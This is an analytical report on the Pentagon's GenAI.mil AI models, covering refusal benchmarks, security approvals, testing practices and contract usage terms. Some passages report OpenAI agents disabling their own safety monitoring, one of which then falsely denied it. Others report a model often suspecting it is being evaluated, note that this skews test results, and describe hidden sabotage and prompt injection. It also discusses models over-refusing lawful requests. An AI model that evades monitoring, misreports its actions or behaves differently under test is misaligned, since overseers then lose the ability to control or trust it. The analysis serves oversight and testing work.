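EdgeRunner's researchers argue that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, because soldiers may need accurate information quickly and in dangerous situations. This argument is strong for a sergeant whose patrol is about to leave, but weaker for an officer writing next month's training plan, who can look in a manual and lose only a few minutes. GenAI.mil is mostly for work like the officer's, and Nextgov reported that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon wants the site's models to be used for combat.

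Johns and colleagues found few refusals but still considered them a risk, because they tended to involve important questions, such as when troops may attack or how they must treat detainees. Such a refusal leaves the person asking to decide without the model's help, which can be better than getting a wrong answer but is worse than getting a correct one.

Models should refuse some requests even when they come from a soldier. The law of war prohibits an order to leave no survivors, and US service members have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly unlawful. If an officer asked a model to write such an order, a model that complied could produce it in seconds. A refusal would not stop the officer from writing it by hand, but it would cause a delay and might make the officer reconsider.

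Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. The phrase is undefined, so her worry is reasonable, but a model that rarely refuses does not necessarily lack safeguards. If two requests in a thousand are unlawful, a model that refuses only those two has a refusal rate of 0.2%. The Pentagon could want either that model or one that also answers the unlawful requests.

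Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can tell lawful requests from unlawful ones. The difference often depends on facts the model cannot check. In ARMOR's question about 15 civilians, the answer depends on the target's military value, and in practice the model would have to accept the user's account of it. An officer who exaggerated the value could make an unlawful attack look lawful.

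The models' legal judgment was also imperfect. A model with 95.4% accuracy gets about 24 of the 519 questions wrong, even with the right answer in front of it. Johns and colleagues found that models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values under uncertainty, and they are therefore least reliable in the cases that need the most judgment. This supports training models to refuse only clear violations, such as killing prisoners, and to leave difficult questions of proportionality to commanders and their lawyers.

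Neither benchmark can show whether a model makes this distinction, because both treat every refusal as a failure. A model that never refused, even when asked to help with a war crime, would get a perfect refusal score on either test. A better test would mix similarly worded lawful and unlawful requests, labeled by military lawyers, and report both refusals of lawful requests and compliance with unlawful ones.

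People also disagree about who should decide what a model refuses. Khlaaf objected to private companies making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility, including what guardrails apply to military use. If the ministry decided instead, the model would refuse only what the ministry already considered wrong. It might refuse to help with a lieutenant's unlawful order but would probably help carry out an unlawful policy set by senior leaders.

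A model can also raise a legal objection without refusing. If reports from December 2025 are accurate, GenAI.mil's chatbot did this when it labeled a boat strike described to it as illegal. Such an answer applies only to the facts in the description, so it can give an officer a reason to call a lawyer but cannot settle whether a real strike was lawful. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate checker that compares a model's output with military rules, flags uncertainty and sends doubtful cases to a person.

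Pentagon staff can also avoid a refusal by asking another model on GenAI.mil. The public versions of Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 answered 42.4%, 42.1% and 4.2% of the veterans' questions, respectively. At least one of the three would answer about 68% of the questions if their failures were independent, but closer to 42% if they all failed on much the same questions.

Switching models helps the sergeant, but it works just as well for the officer who wants an unlawful order written. If one model refuses and another agrees, the refusal delays the officer by about a minute. A ministry that wanted to block certain requests would have to make sure every model on the site refused them.

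## Security approval and safety testing

Before staff can use a model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon has to approve it for the data they will enter. This security approval means reviewers consider the computer system secure enough to hold that data. A safety evaluation tests how the model behaves, for example whether it invents facts, refuses lawful requests or goes beyond its instructions. "Approved" can refer to either, but in Pentagon announcements it usually refers to security approval.

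Vincent reported that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5 by August 2026. In March, Defense One (2026) had published a commentary criticizing the Pentagon for adding Grok despite concerns across agencies about its reliability, and even though it had generated sexualized images of children. The approval doesn't address those objections, because a system can protect data well and still contain a model that behaves badly.

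### What each approval covers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government's shared security review for cloud services. Assessors examine, for example, who can log in, how the supplier encrypts data and how it responds to a break-in. The Pentagon's Impact Levels add military requirements. A company also needs a facility clearance before it can work on classified projects.

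| Approval | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The cloud service's defenses for the most sensitive unclassified data |
| Impact Level 4 | Extra military requirements for controlled unclassified information |
| Impact Level 5 | Tighter separation from other customers, for unclassified data that needs more protection |
| Impact Level 6 | Dedicated infrastructure and security-cleared operators, for data up to secret |
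| Facility clearance | The company itself, including its ownership and key staff |

None of these approvals requires a minimum share of correct answers. A model can invent a stock number even on a secure system, and moving the model from Level 5 to Level 6 would not make it more accurate.

Prompt injection is both a security problem and a behavior problem. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a document and emails a file to an outsider, encryption won't help, because the agent had permission to open the file.

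An approval also applies to a particular version of a model on a particular cloud. Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists the company's government models, called Claude Gov, as approved for classified work on Amazon's Bedrock service, but not for FedRAMP High or Level 5. Another Claude product on the same service is approved for FedRAMP High and Level 5, but not for classified work. Claude Gov's lack of FedRAMP approval does not mean it failed a test, since FedRAMP does not cover classified systems. But a reader who sees that Claude has Level 5 approval may wrongly assume that the approval covers Claude Gov, which refuses less than other versions.

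### How the Pentagon tests a new Claude model

Conventional software usually gets small updates, but to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Earlier test results may therefore no longer hold. According to an August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model's security and evaluate it independently before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with model baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

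This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could check the company's work. But the government's lawyers relied on the same description in their own arguments, so it is good evidence that the testing takes place, though weaker evidence that it is thorough.

Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's can catch different faults than comparing them with a person's. If the old model correctly reported a brigade's fuel shortage and the new one misses it, comparing their answers reveals the problem. If both models miss it, testers need a logistics officer's answer to catch the error. The officer may also be wrong, as people often were in the Air Force's planning trials, so someone has to settle the disagreements.

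Keeping the developer out of the evaluation prevents it from choosing easy questions. But the developer probably knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone else. The Pentagon could ask it for a list of known faults and still run the tests itself.

A test that finds no serious errors is stronger evidence when it uses more prompts. If a model makes a serious error on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing none in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who find no serious errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to half a million prompts a day, about one for each daily user of generative AI at the Pentagon, and assumes that checking each test answer takes three minutes.

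| Test prompts with no serious error | Highest likely error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 1,500 |

The largest test would take ten people almost four weeks. Even then, the result would hold only if the test prompts resembled the ones staff send and the model responded to both the same way.

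### Are the models too opaque to test?

The government's lawyers told the district court in July 2026 that testing cannot settle whether a model is safe to use. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing, paraphrased them as contrasting models with a rifle, which the Pentagon can take apart to check that it meets specifications. The lawyers added that each new version of a model gives the supplier another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail.

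The judge asked whether drones were so different, since a supplier could hide a harmful software component in any shipment. The government's lawyer replied that AI differs even from traditional software because the department cannot look inside a model in the same way.

Testers can find a common fault without knowing its cause, although the lawyers are right that testers cannot find a hidden rule by reading a model's files, which consist mostly of billions of numbers. The lawyers gave the refusals at the CDC as an example of what the Pentagon feared, but the CDC could probably have found many of them by trying its staff's usual questions on the model first.

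A deliberately hidden fault is much harder to find. If a model misbehaved on only one prompt in a million, a test with 30,000 random prompts would have about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. Testers could improve their chances by concentrating on situations where sabotage would be most useful, such as requests about an ongoing operation, but they could not rule out sabotage.

The same doubt applies to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, since the district court noted the government's concession that Anthropic's Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that, in a May brief, the Pentagon also cited a loss of trust in the company as a reason for the risk designation, along with opacity and the pace of development. The district court rejected that reasoning, but a divided appeals court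 upheld a parallel exclusion in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Two of the appeals judges were also concerned about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wants, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to test models before relying on them and to keep a person or another system ready to take over, but it is a weaker reason to prefer one supplier's model to another's, since both are opaque.

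### What the Pentagon has published about behavior

The Pentagon has published more about how to test AI than about how its models performed. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima under its AI office to study the potential uses and risks of generative AI. Early in 2024 the office hired Scale AI to develop a way of testing language models for military use, including test questions and answers that department staff would help write and review. Scale AI later won the Thunderforge contract, so it also sells a system that might have to pass tests it helped design.

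The task force ended in December 2024. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was tasked with speeding up adoption. That month the department also issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, representative users try a system under realistic conditions.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees such tests, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The effect on GenAI.mil is hard to judge, because the office mainly oversees major weapons and other large programs, not office software. But the cut left the department with fewer independent specialists to consult when it extends a model's use from paperwork to planning.

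Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 added a requirement to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them in choosing suppliers. Such a benchmark would test behavior, but it could easily measure the wrong thing. The Defense One commentary on political bias in chatbots warned that multiple-choice political quizzes don't reflect how people use chatbots, and that small prompt changes can affect the answers. Even a good measure of political bias would not show whether a model gets part numbers right.

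In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required a team led by the Pentagon's AI office to develop, by June 2027, a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Until then, different offices may use different tests and pass marks.

### Thirty days or seven months

Hegseth's strategy also set a goal of making the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. It created a board that could waive requirements slowing AI projects, including testing requirements not set by law. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not behave quite as intended.

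ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that it was bringing the model to GenAI.mil, and staff got access on August 31, 203 days later. In mid-June, the company still expected an early July debut (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), about eight weeks before the actual launch. Grok took even longer, 252 days from its announcement in December.

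These waits do not show that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target by six or seven months, because the target runs from a model's public release, while the 203 days run from the announcement of a product that was new to the site. Adding a supplier for the first time probably takes more work than replacing one of its models with a newer one. A fairer check would compare the date Google releases each version of Gemini with the date that version reaches GenAI.mil.

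The long wait also does not show that the models' behavior was tested thoroughly. A Defense One report on the launch attributed the wait to months of security testing. The Pentagon announced Grok and ChatGPT seven weeks apart, but both went live on the same day, so part of the delay may have come from a shared task, such as preparing the site for outside suppliers.

Thirty days could be enough for a useful test if the Pentagon prepared for it. Staff could keep a fixed set of prompts with agreed answers, have software score the simple ones, and check the rest themselves. Without that preparation, the 1,500 hours of checking in the largest test would take nearly the whole month.

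### Do developers' tests cover the government versions?

Developers run safety evaluations and publish many of the results. A ministry could save time by relying on these results, but they apply only if the ministry uses much the same product that the developer tested.

When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The results may still differ because Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, so a commercial model's refusal score is a poor guide to how often Claude Gov will refuse.

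The software around the model can differ too. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, the model in a developer's commercial product might answer ten, and a runtime filter might block eight of those answers, so two would get through. A government version with the same model but no blocking filter would let all ten through. Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot block anything, so results for the commercial product as a whole do not apply to it. Results for the commercial Gemini product may not apply to the Pentagon's version either if Google changes its filters.

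ChatGPT Mil may be closer to the public product, since a February report described it as the same ChatGPT that civilians use. If that was still true at launch, OpenAI's published tests of the underlying model are relevant to GenAI.mil. They would not cover everything staff do there, such as giving the model a unit's own files or saving instructions in a custom GPT.

Developers also tend to test for dangers to the general public, such as whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A defense ministry needs those results, but it also needs to know whether the model omits the word "probably" from an intercept or drafts an unlawful order. The ministry would therefore have to run some tests of its own even if the developer's set were complete.

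### When a model recognizes the test

Any test of behavior assumes that the model acts much the same way when nobody is testing it, an assumption that has become harder to make. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

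The figure alone does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it behaved better because it considered the possibility. Claude is also not available on GenAI.mil. But the finding matters for any ministry that plans to use the newest models, because if a model behaves better in apparent tests, its results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 1% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will measure a rate of about 0.14%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, its rate at work will be 0.91%, nearly seven times as high. More prompts of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the error.

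A defense ministry has an advantage over outside testers because its staff write real prompts every day. If the Pentagon keeps these prompts, testers could give a sample to a new model before its release and compare the answers with the old model's. Real requests, with their typing errors and half-finished thoughts, should look less like a test than questions written for one. The sample would need protection because some of the prompts contain personal data.

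Prompts are easier to reuse than an agent's working environment. To test an agent that orders parts, a unit needs a copy of its stock database, but obviously invented names and numbers in that copy could reveal that the orders are not real. Careful testers would use realistic records and check whether the agent behaves differently when the copy looks more or less artificial.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

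An agent can do harm while trying to complete an ordinary task. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. On October 20 the company described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

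These 19 cases did not involve GenAI.mil, and a failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of tasks the agents completed. The cases do show that the fault can occur at a company that has far more expertise in its own models than a supply office has.

Many of the agents on GenAI.mil probably have little chance to do the same. An agent that only fills in a travel form or drafts a report produces text that a person can read before using it. In November, Marine offices were still waiting for the site to connect to their data and other software. Once an agent can change records, an instruction that seems harmless becomes riskier. For example, a supply clerk might tell an agent to clear a backlog of orders flagged for review, meaning that it should examine each one. The agent could clear the backlog faster by switching off the check that flags the orders.

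A unit can test whether an agent will break rules to finish a task by giving it one that it cannot finish otherwise. For example, testers might use a copy of the supply system and ask the agent to process orders that need an approval no officer has given. A good agent would stop and report the problem. Testers should repeat the task many times with different wording, since an agent that stops when told to "process" the orders might not stop when told to "get them done today".

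Nobody could test every agent on GenAI.mil this way. Testing each of the first 100,000 for one hour would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. The department could concentrate on agents that can send messages, spend money or change records, and leave the checking of form-filling agents to the people who read their output. It would also have to keep track of changes, because the Pentagon plans to add features to ChatGPT Mil over time, and an agent that can only write text today may later be able to act on it.

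Replacing the underlying model can change an agent's behavior even if nobody edits its instructions. The old model may have responded to "resolve the discrepancy" by listing the conflicting records, while its successor corrects them. Each office could keep a few test cases for every agent that can change records and rerun them before switching models, though a 30-day deadline would make this harder.

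Permissions protect more reliably than instructions. An agent that only needs to read stock records should not be able to alter them, however its model interprets a request. Any monitoring software should run under an account that the agent cannot change. Staff should also check an agent's actions against a log it cannot edit, since one of OpenAI's agents gave a false account of what it had done.

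## Usage policies and contract terms

Even if a model passes its security review and behaves well in testing, the contract may not give the Pentagon the right to use it for a particular job. The known terms are mostly consistent on summarizing foreign intelligence and helping an officer plan a strike. They differ on searching data on Americans and letting a model steer an armed drone, and whether these uses are allowed often depends on one or two words.

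### How a public policy becomes binding

A usage policy on a company's website binds a ministry only if a contract incorporates it, and the ministry's contract may be with a different company.

Under Anthropic's terms for government buyers who order through a reseller, the customer and its users may use the service only in compliance with the usage policy. The customer must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it uses the service. If a clerk breaks the policy, the agency breaches the terms, even if the clerk has never read them.

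The data-analysis company Palantir brought Claude to the military through a partnership with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). In this arrangement, the partner agrees to Anthropic's usage policy, and the Pentagon has a separate contract with the partner. Because a contract generally binds only the parties to it, Anthropic would probably have to complain to the partner if an intelligence officer used Claude for something the policy prohibits. The partner would then have to confront its own customer.

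Anthropic's published usage policy lets the company tailor restrictions to the missions and legal powers of certain government customers if it is satisfied with the restrictions and safeguards in the contract. How such an exception is drafted determines whether a use that nobody foresaw is allowed. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions listed what selected agencies could do and left every other restriction in place. In later negotiations with the Pentagon, it offered to drop most restrictions and keep two prohibitions. A military staff that wanted Claude to write fake radio messages to mislead an enemy would need a new exception under the 2024 approach but could go ahead under the later offer, because neither prohibition covers radio deception.

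An exception can also depend on a decision made when it is needed. Under Secretary Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Michael described this as an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a written exception would be far more useful to a military, because a commander under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone.

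### Hegseth's memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to stop accepting such restrictions. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services.

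That order also applies to models the Pentagon gets through contractors. A contractor that has promised the Pentagon every lawful use of a model cannot easily promise the model's developer to prevent some of those uses. The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic was similarly broad and would have given the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors the same freedom.

The memorandum does not include the text of the standard clause, and the wording has varied since. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", Google's reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", and the Pentagon's announcement of its May agreements refers to "lawful operational use". These differences may matter less than who decides what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's lawyers decide first, and a supplier that disagrees has to persuade them, go to court or stop supplying the model.

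A lawful-use clause can also stand next to narrower limits. Seven weeks after the memorandum, the Pentagon accepted some from OpenAI.

### What the suppliers agreed to

The table sets out the main known terms and where each one comes from.

| Supplier and date | Main terms | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Court record |
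| OpenAI, February 2026 | Allows "all lawful purposes". Limits autonomous weapons, high-stakes decisions and monitoring of Americans | Published by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Published by OpenAI |
| xAI, February 2026 | Allows "all lawful use" | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| Google, April 2026 | Allows "any lawful government purpose". Discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, gives Google no veto, and requires help with adjusting filters | Press reports from unnamed sources |
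| Nvidia, May 2026 | No restriction beyond US law and the Constitution | Press report from an unnamed source |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, May 2026 | Allow "lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement, without contract text |

OpenAI is the only supplier that has published contract language, and it chose which passages to publish. The Intercept obtained contract papers that include a "System Oversight" section from OpenAI's February agreement, but the government blacked out the section's entire text. The papers for Google and xAI have no such section. However, The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the missing section is weak evidence that their contracts lack oversight terms.

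#### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language on the same page is narrower. It prohibits using the model to "independently direct" such weapons, and only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This wording leaves room for a model to direct a weapon under human supervision, or without supervision where no such rule requires human control.

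The red line on high-stakes automated decisions has the same limit. Under the contract, the model may not "assume" high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require a human decision-maker's approval. If no rule requires approval, the clause does not add that requirement.

The February language on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A government lawyer could argue that commercially available data is not private, or that a search with a written purpose is not unconstrained. On March 2, OpenAI published an addition that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

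If buying and searching such data is legal, this addition restricts a lawful use, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memorandum. The Pentagon could respond that the new language prohibits only what is already illegal, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws." But the sentence about purchased data would then add almost no restriction, which is a good reason to treat it as a real limit.

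OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so loosening those rules later would not loosen the contract. The published text supports this only in part. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control has no date. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control next year, it could argue that the contract no longer required it either.

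#### Google's terms and the employees' letter

The Information reported the terms of an amendment to Google's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) summarized that report. In the key clause, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

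The wording is weak for a contract. "Shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" can be read as advice, and "not intended for" describes a product's purpose without forbidding anything. A court might still treat the clause as a promise because it begins with the parties' agreement. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If they apply to both, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it.

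Another clause reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. That fairly describes the leaked sentences, though the full contract could contain stronger language. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its technical safeguards, whereas Google has to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

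A Google spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling Reuters that offering access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported.

More than 600 employees of Google's AI and cloud divisions, many of them at DeepMind, signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the deal. They worried that Google could not monitor what happened to its models on a classified network. Stricter wording alone would not solve that problem. They also warned that a wrong decision could do "irreparable damage" to the company's reputation. A similar letter in 2018 had helped end Google's work on Project Maven, but this time the company kept the deal.

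#### xAI and the May agreements

Less is known about xAI's terms. In February a defense official confirmed to Axios that the company had signed an agreement for classified systems, and Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. In March the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that she had pressed the Pentagon for a copy of the agreement.

On May 1 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical, whether the language for OpenAI and xAI had changed since February, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection,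 which had not yet released a model to the public.

The most detailed account of a May agreement concerns Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) quoted a person familiar with the deal, who said Nvidia had agreed not to impose any usage policy or model license that goes beyond US law and the Constitution, and had promised "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions", including the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's announcement uses the same phrase about model developers in general. Some of the other companies may have agreed to similar terms, but the announcement is not a contract and does not show that they did.

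The cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft also host models that other companies developed, and a promise in the host's agreement does not necessarily change the developer's terms.

### Four requests under four sets of terms

The next table applies the known terms to four requests. It uses OpenAI's terms as amended in March and assumes the drone is armed and chooses its own targets.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
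|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize foreign intercepts | Allowed | Allowed, but not for the NSA | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Rank depots for a strike that an officer approves | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the approval is "appropriate" oversight | Allowed if lawful |
| Search purchased location data on Americans | Prohibited if it is mass surveillance | Prohibited if deliberate | Discouraged, with no veto if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
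| Steer a drone without a person | Prohibited | Prohibited only where another rule requires human control | Discouraged, with no veto if lawful | Allowed if lawful |

All four sets of terms generally permit work on foreign intercepts, but OpenAI's depend on who the user is. The company says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. An Army brigade's intelligence section is not such an agency, so it could probably have a model summarize an intercept without one. The contract language that OpenAI published does not include the promise about the NSA, which may be in another part of the contract or may only be an assurance.

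OpenAI's March language prohibits surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate". An analyst who monitors a foreign officer's calls and picks up an American's side of a conversation has not deliberately monitored the American. Searching the same transcripts for that American's name the next day would be much harder to defend. In her letter, Warren asked the Pentagon whether the eight agreements allow incidental surveillance.

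When an officer approves a strike, the officer makes the decision, so the model does not "assume" it under OpenAI's contract. Google's clause explicitly mentions target selection, so the quality of the approval matters. If a model ranks 40 depots and an officer approves the whole list in one minute, the officer spends an average of 1.5 seconds on each. The reported terms do not define "appropriate", so the Pentagon could consider this enough.

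Anthropic's position is less certain. Its 2024 exceptions kept a ban on the use of weapons, and the court's summary of the January 2026 policy does not show whether that ban remained. But the restriction the court described covers only autonomous warfare, and the military was using Claude on Maven Smart System, a platform that supports targeting, during operations against Iran. The question now matters less for the Pentagon, which in September was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

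Suppose an analyst has a purchased file showing the movements of a million phones in the United States and asks a model to list everyone who visited a certain mosque. The known wording of Anthropic's policy clearly prohibits this as mass surveillance, and OpenAI's March language clearly prohibits it as deliberate monitoring. If the analyst instead asks the model to follow the phone of one named American, OpenAI's prohibition would still apply, but Anthropic's might not, because tracking one person may not count as "mass" surveillance.

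OpenAI's language is weaker if the analyst is looking for foreign agents in the same file. The model would process the records of many Americans, but the Pentagon could argue that it did not intend to monitor any of them. It could also argue that a phone's advertising ID is not "identifiable" information. That argument is poor, because the address where a phone is located every night usually identifies its owner.

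xAI's terms allow the search as long as it is legal. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, so the department presumably considers at least the purchases lawful.

Anthropic's policy prohibits using a model to control a drone that kills, even where the law allows it. OpenAI's contract prohibits this only where a rule "requires human control", which depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not clearly require a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within a ten-kilometer square during the next hour. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target but never sees the tanks. If Pentagon lawyers consider that an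 appropriate level of judgment, they can conclude that no rule requires human control over which tanks the drone attacks, and OpenAI's prohibition would not apply.

OpenAI is confident that its model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, mainly because it supplies the model only through the cloud and argues that such a weapon would need the model on board. This technical barrier would have to prevent that use even where the contract's wording does not. Google's clause discourages the use but gives the company no way to stop it if it is lawful. Nvidia's reported terms are the most permissive, since they expressly support developing such weapons.

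### Law or supplier

The first argument for leaving these limits to the law is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In April he told Congress, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

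For practical reasons, the military also needs to know in advance what its tools will do, and an officer could get different answers to the same request from four suppliers with different policies. Suppliers can also change their policies, as OpenAI and Google did when they loosened their rules on military work. Those changes suited the Pentagon, but the companies could tighten their rules just as easily. The changes are also a warning to people who want suppliers to protect the public, because that protection may end when a company's strategy changes.

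The case for limits set by suppliers is strongest where lawmakers wrote the rules before the technology existed. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance" in ways existing law does not address. If an analyst needed ten minutes to study each phone's movements, a file covering a million phones would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. The labor required used to protect most people from being followed, even when no law did. A model that can read the file with little human labor removes that protection without any change in the law, and a supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause has agreed not to object.

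Warren's letter describes a similar gap for lethal autonomous weapons, which no law prohibits the department from using. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on them, but it is the department's own policy. The department can therefore rewrite it, and Warren asked whether it plans to. A contract that defers to "Department policy" thus gives the department some power to change its own obligations.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. This resembles a crane maker's limit on how much a crane can lift, because the maker knows the product's weaknesses and understands the risk of exceeding the limit better than the customer does. But such a limit should change when the product improves, and the customer should be able to test it. Improvement would instead strengthen Anthropic's separate objection to surveillance,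 because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

A single supplier has little power to prevent a particular use of language models. If Anthropic refuses to search phone data, the Pentagon can ask a company that has agreed to every lawful use. Anthropic's refusal would still keep its staff and technology out of the work, and it may draw attention to a gap in the law. But only a rule that applies to all suppliers, or to the Pentagon itself, could reliably stop the search.

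### Bills in Congress

In late April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates hoped to add some to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before the military deploys a system. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time than that might approve the machine's choice without evaluating it.

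If the five-second minimum applied to each target, the officer would need at least three minutes and 20 seconds to approve the 40 depots, instead of one minute. That would prevent the hastiest approvals, but it would not give the officer time to open the intelligence behind each depot. A person could still approve 720 targets an hour.

In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee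 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on one text before it can become law, and a provision in only one version may be dropped. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong limits in the bill.

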